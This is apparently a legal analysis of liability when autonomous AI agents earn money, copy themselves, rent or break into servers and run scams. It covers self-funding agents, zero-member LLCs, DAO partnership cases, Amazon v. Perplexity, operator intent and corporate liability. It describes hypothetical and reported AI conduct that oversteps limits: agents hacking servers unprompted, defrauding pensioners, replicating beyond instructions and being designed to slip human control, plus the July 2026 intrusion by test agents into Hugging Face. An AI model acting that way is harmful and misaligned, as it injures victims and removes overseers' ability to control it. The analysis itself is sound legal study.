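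English law is weaker here. In *Oxford v Moss*, a student obtained the proof of an exam paper, and the court held that he had not stolen the information in it because confidential information is not property that a person can steal. Copying secret weights is therefore not theft in England. Prosecutors would rely on the Computer Misuse Act if the copying involved unauthorised access, or on the offence of fraud by abuse of position if a trusted employee did it. The company could also sue for breach of confidence.

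### When the operator loses interest

Suppose the model is open-weight and the operator stops paying attention in September. The agent continues to find work, pay for both servers and save for a third. Her inattention doesn't make this criminal, because neither country has a general offence of leaving a lawful program running, and an instruction doesn't expire when the person who gave it forgets it.

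In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe three ways to handle money when such an agent copies itself. Each copy may have its own wallet and keep everything it earns, all the copies may share one wallet with the developer, or each copy may have a private wallet and pass part of its surplus to the developer as a kind of tax. They expect the versions that pay the developer to appear first, since developers would profit from them.

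If the developer receives a share of the money, she is easy to identify as the owner of that share. She probably also owns the coins in wallets she never touches. She can't give them to the agent, because a gift needs a recipient who can own property, so they remain hers unless she transfers them to a person or abandons them. In American law, abandoned property generally belongs to the first person who takes possession of it intending to keep it. English law is less clear on whether an owner can give up property by abandoning it. If the coins had no owner, a stranger who worked out the private key and emptied the wallet might not be guilty of theft, because the Theft Act requires property that belongs to someone else. He might still be guilty of hacking if he broke into the server to get the key.

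Abandonment is harder to establish if the operator kept some control, and the servers that Dogariu and Pouwelse designed remain partly under human control. A server that is about to expire and can find no other copy sends its bitcoin to an address belonging to the person who started the first server. Each server also checks the project's code repository every minute and installs any new code, so anyone who controls the repository can change or stop every copy at once. Under the current design, a court would have little difficulty finding a human who looked like an owner, but the researchers plan to remove the fallback address and put code changes to a vote.

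The agent's contracts raise a similar problem. If the operator authorised the agent to rent servers, she is probably bound by its later orders, including ones she would find absurd. If she had told it to stop and it went on using her name, the statements on the order form would be false, and the provider might have no one to hold to the contract. A provider paid in advance has little reason to care, because it can keep the money for the days it has supplied and reuse the machine when the next payment doesn't arrive.

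Qu and colleagues suggest that the law could recognise such an agent as a person for limited purposes, so that a court could fine it, order it to stop, or require it to carry insurance. They also warn that people might use the agent's separate identity to escape liability for harm they had arranged. As a compromise, they would let courts reach the agent's assets while keeping the people who enabled or profited from it liable.

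### A company without members

The operator could avoid most of these questions by forming a company to own the wallet and rent the servers. The company would be a legal person, so it could own bitcoin and sign contracts. In the United States she would probably choose a limited liability company (LLC), which is usually controlled by humans and whose owners, called members, do not normally have to pay its debts.

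Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, argued that a program could control a company that has no owner. A human forms an LLC whose operating agreement, the contract that governs how the company is run, commits it to act on a particular program's decisions. The human transfers the wallet to the company and then resigns as its only member. If the company survives the resignation, it is a legal person that does what the program decides and belongs to nobody.

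Whether an LLC can survive without members depends on state law. Many LLC statutes dissolve a company that has had no members for a certain period, often 90 days. Bayern reads some of these statutes as allowing the operating agreement to override that rule. It is enough for one state to permit this, because American courts apply the law of the state where a company was formed to questions about how it is run (the internal affairs doctrine). Bayern (2019) concludes that only a fundamental overhaul of business law would prevent such companies.

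Bayern's later essay, *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019), lists the reasons people give for thinking courts would reject this. His reading of the statutes may be too unfamiliar to lawyers. Judges may be afraid of robots, or may hold that law exists to serve humans. The strongest reaction he reports came from a critic who wrote that "the survival of the human race may depend" on rejecting his premises. In his best reply, Bayern points out that an LLC might have thousands of members who can act only if all of them agree. It has human owners on paper, but none of them can do anything, and nobody doubts that it is a valid company.

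That reply works well against a judge who objects only that the register of members is empty, but it is a weaker prediction of what courts would do, because a court that disliked the result could respond in other ways. American courts sometimes disregard a company and hold the people behind it liable if they used it to evade their obligations, and a state can usually ask a court to dissolve a company that abuses its status. In Cambridge University Press' *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of Autonomous Organizations* (2021), Bayern accepted that "everything is subject to dispute" in law. No court seems to have ruled on a company that was deliberately left to a program. In England, the Companies Act 2006 would be an obstacle to the plan because it requires every company to have at least one human director.

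Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have recently banned legal personhood for AI systems, and some of the sponsors gave religious reasons, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*. Tennessee's governor signed its ban in 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026). Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

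These bans change little for the example agent, which already could not own its wallet. They may not stop Bayern's company either, because there the legal person is the LLC, which has only agreed to obey the AI system. According to BillTrack50, Oklahoma's bill expressly preserves the status of corporations and other entities that the law already recognises. Bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin go further and would bar AI systems from owning property or holding corporate office, which might prevent a company from naming a program as its manager. A careful lawyer would try to get around this by giving the program no title and writing its role into the operating agreement, or by forming the company in another state. Denying an AI system personhood does not make it a crime for the system to do paid work, rent a server or copy itself.

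### Token holders as partners

If nobody forms a company, a court may decide that the people behind the agent have formed a partnership without meaning to. American courts have reached similar conclusions about decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). A DAO is a group whose members use digital tokens to vote on how to run a piece of software, usually a protocol on a blockchain. An agent's developer could likewise sell tokens that let holders vote on how to run the agent.

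The two best-known cases concern one protocol, called bZx and later Ooki, which let people borrow cryptocurrency to place larger bets. Its founders ran it through a company until August 2021, when they handed control to the token holders. According to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American derivatives regulator, a key purpose of the handover was to make the business "enforcement-proof". Latham & Watkins' *What's Next for DAOs in the Wake of the Ooki Decision* (2023) describes how the CFTC responded by treating the DAO as an unincorporated association of the holders who had voted their tokens.

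The CFTC sued the Ooki DAO for running an illegal trading platform and delivered the court papers through the DAO's online forum and website chat box. Nobody defended the case. Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* points out that doing so would have marked a person as a member. Claiming the scamming agent's wallet would have exposed its operator in much the same way. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the DAO was an unincorporated association under both California and federal law. In June 2023 the court ordered it to pay $643,542 and banned it from trading, according to the CFTC (2023). The order also extended to companies that provided its web hosting and domain names. The judgment carries limited weight as a precedent because the DAO never appeared and only four outside groups, which had filed briefs, argued the other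 side.

The second case followed a theft in November 2021, when a hacker tricked a bZx developer into revealing private keys and took about $55 million. Nineteen users, who had lost about $1.7 million in total, sued the founders and several investors for negligence, according to Midpage's *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023). They argued that everyone who held the tokens was a partner. In March 2023 the judge allowed the claim to go ahead, finding it plausible that the DAO was a general partnership. Each partner in a general partnership can be liable for all of its debts, according to JD Supra's *DAO or Dare*. The judge also criticized the founders' hope of avoiding regulators, writing that courts do not tolerate partnerships that seek "all the advantages of commercial intercourse without corresponding liabilities".

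Dechert's *Federal Court Holds DAO Members Can Be Treated as General Partners* cautions that, at that stage, the judge had to assume the users' version of the facts was true. A later ruling on another organisation, Lido DAO, was narrower. One investor held tokens, but the plaintiff had not alleged that the investor took part in governing the DAO. Winston & Strawn's *DAOs Watch Out* (2024) notes that not all courts accept that every token holder is a partner.

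The cases matter most for a self-funding agent when humans take its profits. If 200 people bought tokens in the example agent, voted on what work it should do and shared what was left after the rent, they would look very much like partners, and a customer whose database the agent wrecked could try to recover the whole loss from the richest of them. If one operator takes the profits, there is no partnership, but she owes the debts herself. The cases are much less useful if no human votes or takes a share, because American law defines a partnership as two or more persons carrying on a business for profit as co-owners, and an agent and its copy do not count as two persons.

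### Taxes, licences and disclosure

The CFTC objected that nobody had registered the trading platform or checked who its customers were, not that software ran it without human managers. An AI agent that earns its own money may be subject to many rules of this kind. The table gives four American examples.

| Duty | Who owes it | What can follow from a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Report income and pay tax on it | Whoever owns the earnings | Up to 1 year in prison for wilfully not filing a federal return, or 5 years for wilful evasion |
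| Obtain a licence before transferring other people's money as a business | Anyone who knowingly runs or owns the business | Up to 5 years in prison under section 1960 of the federal criminal code |
| Register before running a derivatives platform | Whoever operates it | Civil penalties and trading bans, and prison for wilful breaches |
| Do not mislead a customer about dealing with a bot in order to make a sale (California) | The person who uses the bot | Civil penalties under state consumer law |

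Writing software for customers needs no licence. If the agent began passing customers' coins to third parties for a fee because that earned more money, the second row would apply. An operator who knew about the new business and let it continue could be guilty of an offence even if every customer was satisfied.

The tax owed may be small. The United States treats cryptocurrency as property, so a cryptocurrency payment counts as income at its dollar value on the day it arrives. A business can normally deduct server rent as an expense. An agent that takes in $15,840 a month and spends all of it on one server therefore makes almost no taxable profit, but another $15,840 held at the end of the year for the second server is profit. If the operator no longer cares whether the agent makes money, the tax authorities could argue that she isn't running a business, and she might then owe tax on the income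 without being able to deduct the rent.

These duties apply whether or not the agent copies itself. An operator who conceals the earnings of a single agent can go to prison for tax evasion. An operator who runs 200 copies, declares all their earnings and tells every customer that they are dealing with software breaks none of these rules. If she let the agent decide for itself when to copy, however, every copy after the first would cross the replication red line.

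## Whether a human can be charged when nobody directed the act

An operator who asked her AI agent to break into a server is the obvious defendant. If she asked for something else, or stopped giving instructions months earlier, the prosecutor has to explain why she is responsible for the break-in. A federal appeals court considered a closely related problem in August 2026, in a dispute about online shopping.

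### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet, which runs on the user's own computer. Comet includes an optional agent, the Assistant, which can find and buy products on websites such as Amazon. When a user asks for a product, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to do next, according to a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). Only the browser exchanges data with Amazon.

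Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) reports that Perplexity decided against a label that would have let Amazon detect when the Assistant was active and block it. Technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter also failed to keep the Assistant out, so in November 2025 Amazon sued under section 1030(a)(2) of the CFAA and California's similar statute.

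In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney called the question close but granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She had a precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let a platform shut out another company in that case even though users had willingly given that company their passwords.

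Perplexity appealed. According to a news report on Stockopedia, Judge John Hinderaker asked at the hearing, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be handing Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers.

On 4 August 2026 the panel lifted the injunction without answering Hinderaker's question. The judges found that Perplexity's own servers had never communicated with Amazon's, and that Perplexity had not accessed Amazon through the Assistant either. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the judges read "whoever" to mean a person. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes their description of the Assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". On that reading, the person who accessed Amazon was the user.

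The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The rule mattered in a civil case because the same words define both the civil claim and the crime. If the Assistant's visits had counted as hacking by Perplexity, shoppers who used the Assistant might have been guilty of aiding the crime.

The panel kept its ruling narrow, writing that it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" and leaving open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* notes that the result might differ for a company that controlled its agent more closely, or whose servers contacted the website directly. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out that the judges did not decide whether the visits were authorised, because they had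 already found that Perplexity accessed nothing.

Amazon asked a larger panel of the same court to rehear the case, arguing that the three judges had applied the wrong standard of review, according to Mealey's *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review Of Agentic AI Injunction* (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September. Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint in the trial court, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals judges something inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The panel had limited its holding to the record before it, so new evidence about those servers could reopen the question of who accessed what.

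### Who enters when no user asked

EFF, whose brief the judges had praised, wrote that questions about an AI system's intent were irrelevant in this case because users operated the Assistant. Those questions become relevant when nobody is operating the agent.

Suppose the example agent runs short of money in June and breaks into a company's eight-GPU server while its operator is asleep. On the Ninth Circuit's reading, the agent can't be the one who accesses the server. The developer of the open-weight model is further from the act than Perplexity was, because the developer's computers exchange nothing with the agent. That leaves the operator, who started the program and rented the machine that sent the commands. A court could naturally say that she accessed the server, using the agent as her tool.

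But the CFAA requires the operator to access the server intentionally, and she doesn't meet that requirement just because the AI that accessed it was her tool. The judges didn't have to consider access and intention separately, because the shoppers wanted what the Assistant did for them. In the June break-in, a court could hold either that the operator accessed the server without intending to or that no person accessed it, and she couldn't be convicted under the CFAA in either case.

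Whether she can be charged therefore depends on what she intended or knew. She may have ordered the crime, set a broad goal such as making money and left the method to the agent, or never imagined that the agent would break the law.

### When the operator orders the crime

Section 2(b) of the federal criminal code clearly covers a person who tells an AI agent to break into somebody's GPU server and run there. It treats anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" as if they had done it themselves, provided the act would be a federal offence if they or another person performed it directly. The intermediary can be a program, or an innocent person such as a clerk who unknowingly files a false form for his boss.

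The defendant need not choose the victim or the method. Under section 1 of England's Computer Misuse Act, the intent need not be directed at any particular computer, so an order to find any badly defended server is enough. English courts have also long been willing to convict when a crime happens in a way the defendant did not plan. In a case from 1840, Catherine Michael wanted her baby dead, so she gave the baby's nurse a bottle of laudanum and said it was medicine. The nurse saw no need for it and left it on the mantelpiece, where a five-year-old found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. Michael was guilty of murder.

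Models often refuse such orders, but the person who gives one may still have committed a crime. Under the Serious Crime Act 2007, a woman who asks a human hacker to break into a server has encouraged a crime even if he refuses. An AI agent can't commit a crime, so she has encouraged none by asking it. However, section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act requires only that she make a computer perform a function, and that computer can be her own laptop displaying the refusal. On that wording, she may have committed the full offence by typing the order. American prosecutors would have to charge an attempt and persuade a jury that typing the order was a substantial step towards the break-in.

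The agent might also commit a different crime from the one its user ordered. For example, a user tells an agent to break into a server, but it fails and rents one with a stranger's card details instead. She would still be guilty of attempted hacking, but she did not wilfully cause the fraud unless she saw the new plan and let it proceed.

Under section 2(a), a helper is guilty of aiding and abetting only if somebody else commits the offence and the helper intends it to succeed. For example, a man who gives an operator a list of stolen passwords for her agent can be an accomplice to her hacking. But if the agent acts unprompted, nobody has committed an offence that the operator could have aided.

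### When she asks only for money

Suppose she writes "make enough money to pay for your server", and the agent turns to the grandson scam after a month of badly paid freelance work. Wire fraud requires intent to defraud, and she may say that she expected the agent to write software.

The exact wording of an operator's instruction affects whether it shows intent. In *Holloway v. United States* (1999), the Supreme Court held that a carjacker who was prepared to hurt drivers only if they resisted met a statute's requirement of intent to kill or seriously harm. An operator who writes "honestly if you can, by fraud if you can't" has the same kind of conditional intention. "I don't care how" is weaker evidence of intent, because a person can be indifferent to a crime without wanting it to happen.

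Prosecutors would also look at how the operator had set up the agent. If she chose a model retrained never to refuse, and gave it voice-cloning software and a list of pensioners' telephone numbers, a jury could infer that her instruction to "make money" was an instruction to steal. Such cases may be easier to prove than ordinary conspiracies, because her instructions are in writing and the agent's logs may show what it reported back to her.

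Hacking is harder to charge. When Congress revised the CFAA in 1986, it replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in (a)(2), and the Senate committee explained that the conduct or its result had to be the person's "conscious objective". An operator who thinks her agent will probably break into something, but would rather it didn't, lacks that objective.

Wilful blindness only partly helps the prosecutor. The leading case, *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), was a civil patent dispute. A company had copied a rival's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check its product for patent infringement without telling him about the copying. The Supreme Court borrowed the test from criminal law, which requires that a defendant believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The Court added that knowing of a substantial risk is not enough.

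An operator who sees three complaints from defrauded pensioners and then sets her email program to delete any more would probably meet the test for willful blindness, but one who never reads the logs because she finds them boring would not. The test also concerns facts that already exist, and when an operator starts the agent, there is no scam yet, only a chance that one will happen later.

A court can treat willful blindness as knowledge, but not as purpose, so the difference between two common instructions matters. If an operator told the agent to find itself a server, she intended it to get into a computer and avoided learning only whether it had permission. If she told it to make money, she may have had no intention about computers at all, and deliberately not reading the logs doesn't give her one.

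Her position worsens once she knows what the agent is doing. If she discovers that it is running scams and tops up its budget anyway, the payment is a new act, made with knowledge of the fraud. Her liability is less clear if she merely does nothing. Criminal law does not usually punish inaction, but English law makes an exception for people who create a danger. In *R v Miller* (1983), a squatter fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering, and went to sleep in another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because he had accidentally started the fire and did nothing about it once he knew. An operator who discovers that her agent is inside a hospital's network and does nothing seems to be in a similar position. However, no court seems to have applied *Miller* to a computer offence, and her intention would still be in dispute.

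### Whether recklessness fills the gap

Some lawyers think existing law can deal with an operator who took a foolish risk. Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, says in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) that the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that was "reckless in the way that it tests its AI agents". If so, it should be able to charge reckless individuals too.

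The most obvious charge is reckless damage under section 1030(a)(5)(B) of the CFAA, which requires intentional access but only recklessness about the damage. An operator who deliberately sends her agent into a hospital's network, knowing it might crash the patient records system, can be guilty if it does. If she only took the risk that her agent might break into a hospital, she is not guilty of this offence, however bad the damage.

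The prosecution of Robert Morris for releasing a self-copying program in 1988 shows how this division works. Morris, a Cornell student, wanted to demonstrate how weak computer security was. He released the program from a computer at MIT to hide its origin. It got into other machines by exploiting flaws in their email and user-lookup programs and by guessing passwords.

Morris had tried to limit the copying. The program checked whether each machine already had a copy, and normally left it alone if it did. He worried that defenders would make their machines falsely report having a copy, so he had the program install itself anyway every seventh time. He badly underestimated how often it would check. Machines across the country slowed down or crashed, and dealing with the program cost individual sites between $200 and more than $53,000. When he realised what was happening, he and a friend at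 Harvard sent out anonymous instructions for killing it, but the instructions arrived too late to help because the network was clogged.

Morris argued that he had never intended the damage. The appeals court held in 1991 that the statute, as then written, required intent only for the unauthorised access, not for the harm that followed. Morris received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. Congress has since rewritten the provision, and the same conduct today would fall under (a)(5)(C), or under (a)(5)(B) if the person consciously risked the damage.

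The case is a weaker guide to AI agents than Cohen and colleagues suggest, because Morris wrote his program to get into computers he had no permission to enter and was surprised only by how fast it spread. An operator who asked an agent to earn freelance income would not have expected it to break into a computer at all.

A prosecutor could argue that the operator intentionally accessed the hospital's computers because she intentionally started the agent that accessed them. That reasoning would treat anyone who starts a program on purpose as intending everything it does, even someone whose computer has caught a virus. A court that took the rule of lenity seriously would probably reject it.

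English law has the same gap. Under section 3 of the Computer Misuse Act, recklessness about impairing a computer is enough, but the person must know that the act is unauthorised. Section 3ZA, which Parliament added in 2015 for attacks that risk serious damage to human welfare, the environment, the economy or national security, also accepts recklessness about the damage but requires the same knowledge. It can carry a life sentence. Fraud law is somewhat more flexible. Several American appeals courts accept reckless indifference to the truth as evidence of intent to defraud, and section 2 of the Fraud Act covers a person who knows that a statement might be untrue. But both rules were designed for people who make statements themselves, and the operator didn't tell the pensioner anything.

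Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, disagrees with Zweiback. He told Tucker that even if an AI agent does something intentionally, it would be "pretty hard to attribute" that intention to the company behind it. The wording of the hacking offences better supports Raj's view. Zweiback may be right about an operator who knew she was releasing an agent onto other people's machines, but in that case the prosecutor would hardly need to rely on recklessness.

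Jack Nelson, a security officer and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compared the problem to owning a tiger and not locking its cage. The comparison works best in civil law, where the keeper of a wild animal usually has to pay for the harm it does even if she was careful. A criminal conviction requires an offence that covers failing to control the animal. England has one for dogs, but there is no equivalent for AI agents. Under the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991, the owner of a dog that is dangerously out of control commits an offence even if she didn't know it was dangerous, and she can go to prison for up to 14 years if it kills somebody.

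Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reports that US Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to make both operators and developers of AI agents criminally liable for hacking. At a Senate hearing the day before, Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, said that cybercrime without human intent was hard to prosecute under existing law. The bill would amend the CFAA to cover operators who know that their agent will recklessly cause damage or loss, according to a Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. On this description, it would still not cover an operator who never imagined a break-in.

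Prosecutors may not want to test the limits of existing law in the meantime. Tucker reports that FBI director Kash Patel told Congress in September 2026 that the bureau should pursue people who created rogue models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". Pursuing only those people would leave out nearly everyone whose case is legally difficult.

### The bot that bought ecstasy

In a well-known case from October 2014, two artists working in Switzerland, Carmen Weisskopf and Domagoj Smoljo, let a program choose its own purchases, knowing that some might be illegal. They gave the program, called the Random Darknet Shopper, $100 in bitcoin a week. It picked items at random from Agora, an online black market, and had them sent to a gallery in St. Gallen, where the artists displayed them. It bought fake designer jeans, a scan of a Hungarian passport, a baseball cap with a hidden camera and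 ten ecstasy pills.

Prosecutors seized the exhibits in January 2015, the day after the show closed. Three months later they returned everything except the pills, which they destroyed, and charged nobody. They accepted that the public interest in the questions raised by the work justified displaying the drugs. Their reasons had little to do with whether the law could punish a robot, although the case is sometimes told that way. The artists never blamed the program, and Smoljo told reporters that they were responsible for whatever it did because they had run the code.

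Without the artistic justification, the artists would have risked conviction, because they knew that Agora sold drugs and they kept the pills after opening the parcel. Swiss law also defines intention more broadly than American or English law does. Under Article 12 of the Swiss Criminal Code, a person acts wilfully if he thinks it possible that he will bring about the offence and accepts that outcome. German courts use a similar concept. An operator who realises that her agent may break into a server, accepts this and leaves it running could therefore be guilty of intentional hacking in Switzerland, but would be only reckless in England or the United States.

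The table applies these rules to a case in which an operator tells her agent to find itself a server and keep running, and the agent then breaks into one or lies to a provider to get one.

| The operator's state of mind | CFAA hacking | Wire fraud | Computer Misuse Act, section 1 | Swiss hacking offence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She wants it to break in or lie if honest means fail | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
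| She thinks it very probably is doing so and avoids finding out | Arguable | Arguable | Probably | Yes |
| She knows there is a real risk and accepts it | No | Usually not | No | Probably |
| The possibility never occurs to her | No | No | No | No |

The "arguable" entries depend on how far a court will accept avoidance in place of intention. If the instruction had been only to make money, the case in the second row would be weaker for all three American and English offences.

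### Responsibility gaps and punishing the machine

Philosophers were already discussing the case in the bottom row of the table in 2004, when Andreas Matthias argued that the makers and operators of machines that learn can't predict what the machines will do, and so can't fairly be held responsible for it. He called this a responsibility gap. Daniel Tigard replied in 2021 that there is no such gap, because moral responsibility is a flexible practice that can adapt to new kinds of machine. He may be right about morality, but prosecutors have to work with the offences as they are written, and a judge who extended them to cover an unforeseen machine would be convicting people under a rule that nobody could have known.

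In 2010, Gabriel Hallevy, an Israeli criminal lawyer, proposed three ways of dealing with AI offences. One treats the AI system as an innocent agent of whoever used it to commit the crime, which is close to what section 2(b) already does. Another would make programmers and users liable for offences that were a natural and probable consequence of their conduct, even if they didn't intend them. The third would convict the AI system itself.

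The natural-consequence model is the one that would cover an operator who set a broad goal, but it goes further than existing law supports. American courts have used the idea mainly to hold one criminal responsible for another's further crimes, so it depends on the defendant having already meant to commit an offence. Hallevy treats the merely careless person separately and would convict her only of offences for which negligence is enough, which excludes fraud and hacking. England has moved further from the idea. In *R v Jogee* (2016), the Supreme Court held that foreseeing another person's crime is only evidence of intending to help with it.

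Convicting the machine has practical problems that Hallevy's proposed punishments don't solve. He suggested deleting the software as the equivalent of the death penalty and shutting it down for a time as the equivalent of prison. If the convicted agent has already copied itself to six other servers, a court would have to decide whether the copies are the same offender and then locate them.

In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch took the idea of punishing AI systems more seriously than most critics. They focused on what they called hard AI crimes, where an AI system does something that would be criminal if a human did it but no human is to blame. They thought punishing the system could do some good, for instance by publicly condemning the harm and giving owners a reason to be careful with a system they might lose. They also pointed out that many objections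 to punishing AI systems apply to companies. A company has no mind of its own, but the law attributes its employees' states of mind to it.

That analogy is weakest for hard AI crimes, where it would be needed, because there are no guilty humans whose knowledge a court could attribute to the system. Abbott and Sarch ultimately preferred to expand civil liability and create modest new offences for people who negligently design, test or operate AI systems, rather than punish the systems themselves. They also suggested that the law could require an AI system to have a named responsible person, who would face penalties for neglecting specific duties.

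Other lawyers think even this may go too far. In a 2016 article on self-driving cars, Sabine Gless, Emily Silverman and Thomas Weigend agreed that robots can't be punished, but argued that their operators should be criminally liable only for failing to take reasonable precautions. They reasoned that because society benefits from these machines, it should accept some of the remaining risk. This argument is weaker for an agent that someone left running unsupervised with a wallet than for a car that makes fewer mistakes than a human driver.

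Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argued in 2024 for relying on familiar doctrine. They described AI systems as risky agents without intentions, and proposed judging the people who use them by objective standards, such as whether they took reasonable care. Courts already do this in negligence cases, and the thirty-two pensioners might recover their money that way if the operator can pay. A prosecutor can't use this approach, because fraud and hacking depend on what the defendant actually intended or knew, and a jury can't convict her of either just for failing to take reasonable care.

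A negligence offence would reach more operators over time. In 2023, someone who left an agent running could plausibly say it had never occurred to her that it might hack anything. A jury would be less inclined to believe her after the intrusions that the large AI companies disclosed in the summer of 2026. Whether she foresaw the risk makes no difference under the present hacking statutes, because they require her to have intended the access, and she could foresee the risk without intending it.

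## Whether the company behind the system can be charged

The operator in the example so far has been one woman with a small prepaid budget, but the most capable agents belong to companies. A company has more money to pay fines and more staff who might have known what an agent was doing. To convict a company of fraud or hacking, a court normally treats the conduct and intentions of particular people as the company's own.

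### Borrowing an employee's guilt

American federal courts readily hold companies criminally liable for their employees' crimes. In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), managers at a railway had paid illegal rebates to sugar shippers, and the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the railway itself. Under the rule of respondeat superior ("let the master answer"), a company is guilty if an employee or other agent commits a crime in the course of his work and at least partly for the company's benefit.

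A company can be guilty of a crime its employee commits even if it told the employee not to commit it. In the early 1970s a purchasing agent at a Hilton hotel in Oregon threatened to stop buying from suppliers who would not contribute to a local tourism association. This broke antitrust law and company policy, and his manager had twice told him not to take part. An appeals court still upheld Hilton's conviction. If an engineer ordered an AI agent to hijack a rival's GPUs to cut his employer's cloud bill, the employer could be guilty too, even if its policy prohibited this.

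The engineer commits the crime in that example. If the AI agent hijacked the GPUs unprompted, respondeat superior would not apply, because the "agent" in that rule has to be a person.

Prosecutors have sometimes tried to prove a company's guilt by adding together what several employees knew, instead of proving that any one employee was guilty. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash on 31 occasions, each time using several cheques for smaller amounts. The bank was required to report cash withdrawals above $10,000 but had not reported these. The appeals court approved the judge's instruction to the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew, so it was enough if one employee knew about the withdrawals and another knew about the duty to report such withdrawals.

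This idea of collective knowledge remains disputed because a company can be convicted under it even if nobody there did anything wrong. In 2010 a federal appeals court in Washington refused to use it in a civil fraud case against a government contractor, holding that pieces of innocent knowledge held by different employees do not together amount to guilty knowledge by the company.

Adding together what different employees know would help prosecutors only a little in cases about AI agents. Suppose one engineer knows that a model sometimes attacks computers it was told to leave alone, and another knows that nobody reads its logs at weekends. Their combined knowledge would show that the company knew of a serious risk of a break-in, but knowing of a risk is not the intention the CFAA requires.

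### Senior managers and the duty to prevent fraud

When deciding whether a company is guilty of a crime, English courts have traditionally looked only at the conduct of its most senior people. In a 1971 case about overpriced washing powder, the House of Lords treated a supermarket manager as too junior for his mistakes to count as Tesco's. This made large companies hard to convict, since their directors rarely commit frauds themselves.

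The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 widened the rule by making a company guilty of fraud or another listed economic crime if a senior manager commits it while acting within their actual or apparent authority. A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in running a substantial part of the business, so the head of an AI laboratory's testing team could well qualify. Hacking was not on the list, but the government introduced a bill in 2025 to extend the rule to all offences.

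The same Act created an offence of failing to prevent fraud, in force since 1 September 2025. It applies to large organisations, which are those with at least two of the following: more than 250 employees, more than £36 million in turnover, and more than £18 million in assets. The organisation is guilty if an employee, agent, subsidiary or anyone else providing services for it commits fraud intending to benefit the organisation or its clients, even if its bosses did not know about it. It has a defence if it proves that it had reasonable procedures for preventing fraud, or that it was reasonable to have none.

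To convict a company of this offence, the prosecutor must first prove that an associated *person* committed a fraud. This limits its use against companies that run AI agents, although its test of whether the company took proper care seems to suit such cases. If a company's sales agent is a language model that lies to customers, and nobody at the company has noticed, no person has committed fraud. But if a product manager notices the lies and leaves the model running because sales are up, he may be guilty of fraud, and the company would then have to defend its procedures.

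Article 12 of the Budapest Convention goes further towards punishing poor supervision. Its first paragraph requires member countries to make companies liable for computer crimes that somebody in a leading position commits for the company's benefit. Its second covers crimes that more junior people were able to commit because a leading person failed to supervise them. The liability may be criminal, civil or administrative. However, the article requires the offender to be a "natural person", meaning a human being.

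| Rule | Whose offence the prosecutor must prove | What connects it to the company | Can good precautions save the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondeat superior (United States) | Any employee or agent | He acted in the course of his work, partly to benefit the company | No, though prosecutors may decide not to charge |
| Senior-manager rule (UK) | A senior manager | He acted within his actual or apparent authority | No |
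| Failure to prevent fraud (UK) | Anyone providing services for a large organisation | He intended to benefit it or its clients | Yes, if the company proves they were reasonable |
| Budapest Convention, Article 12(2) | A human acting under the company's authority | A leading person's poor supervision made the offence possible | Probably, since the fault lies in the supervision |

Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, writes that the American and English systems both require a human with a guilty mind. There may not have been one in the case Slabe was writing about.

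### The intrusions of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. No human directed the intrusion. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the court filing described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed five days later that its models were responsible.

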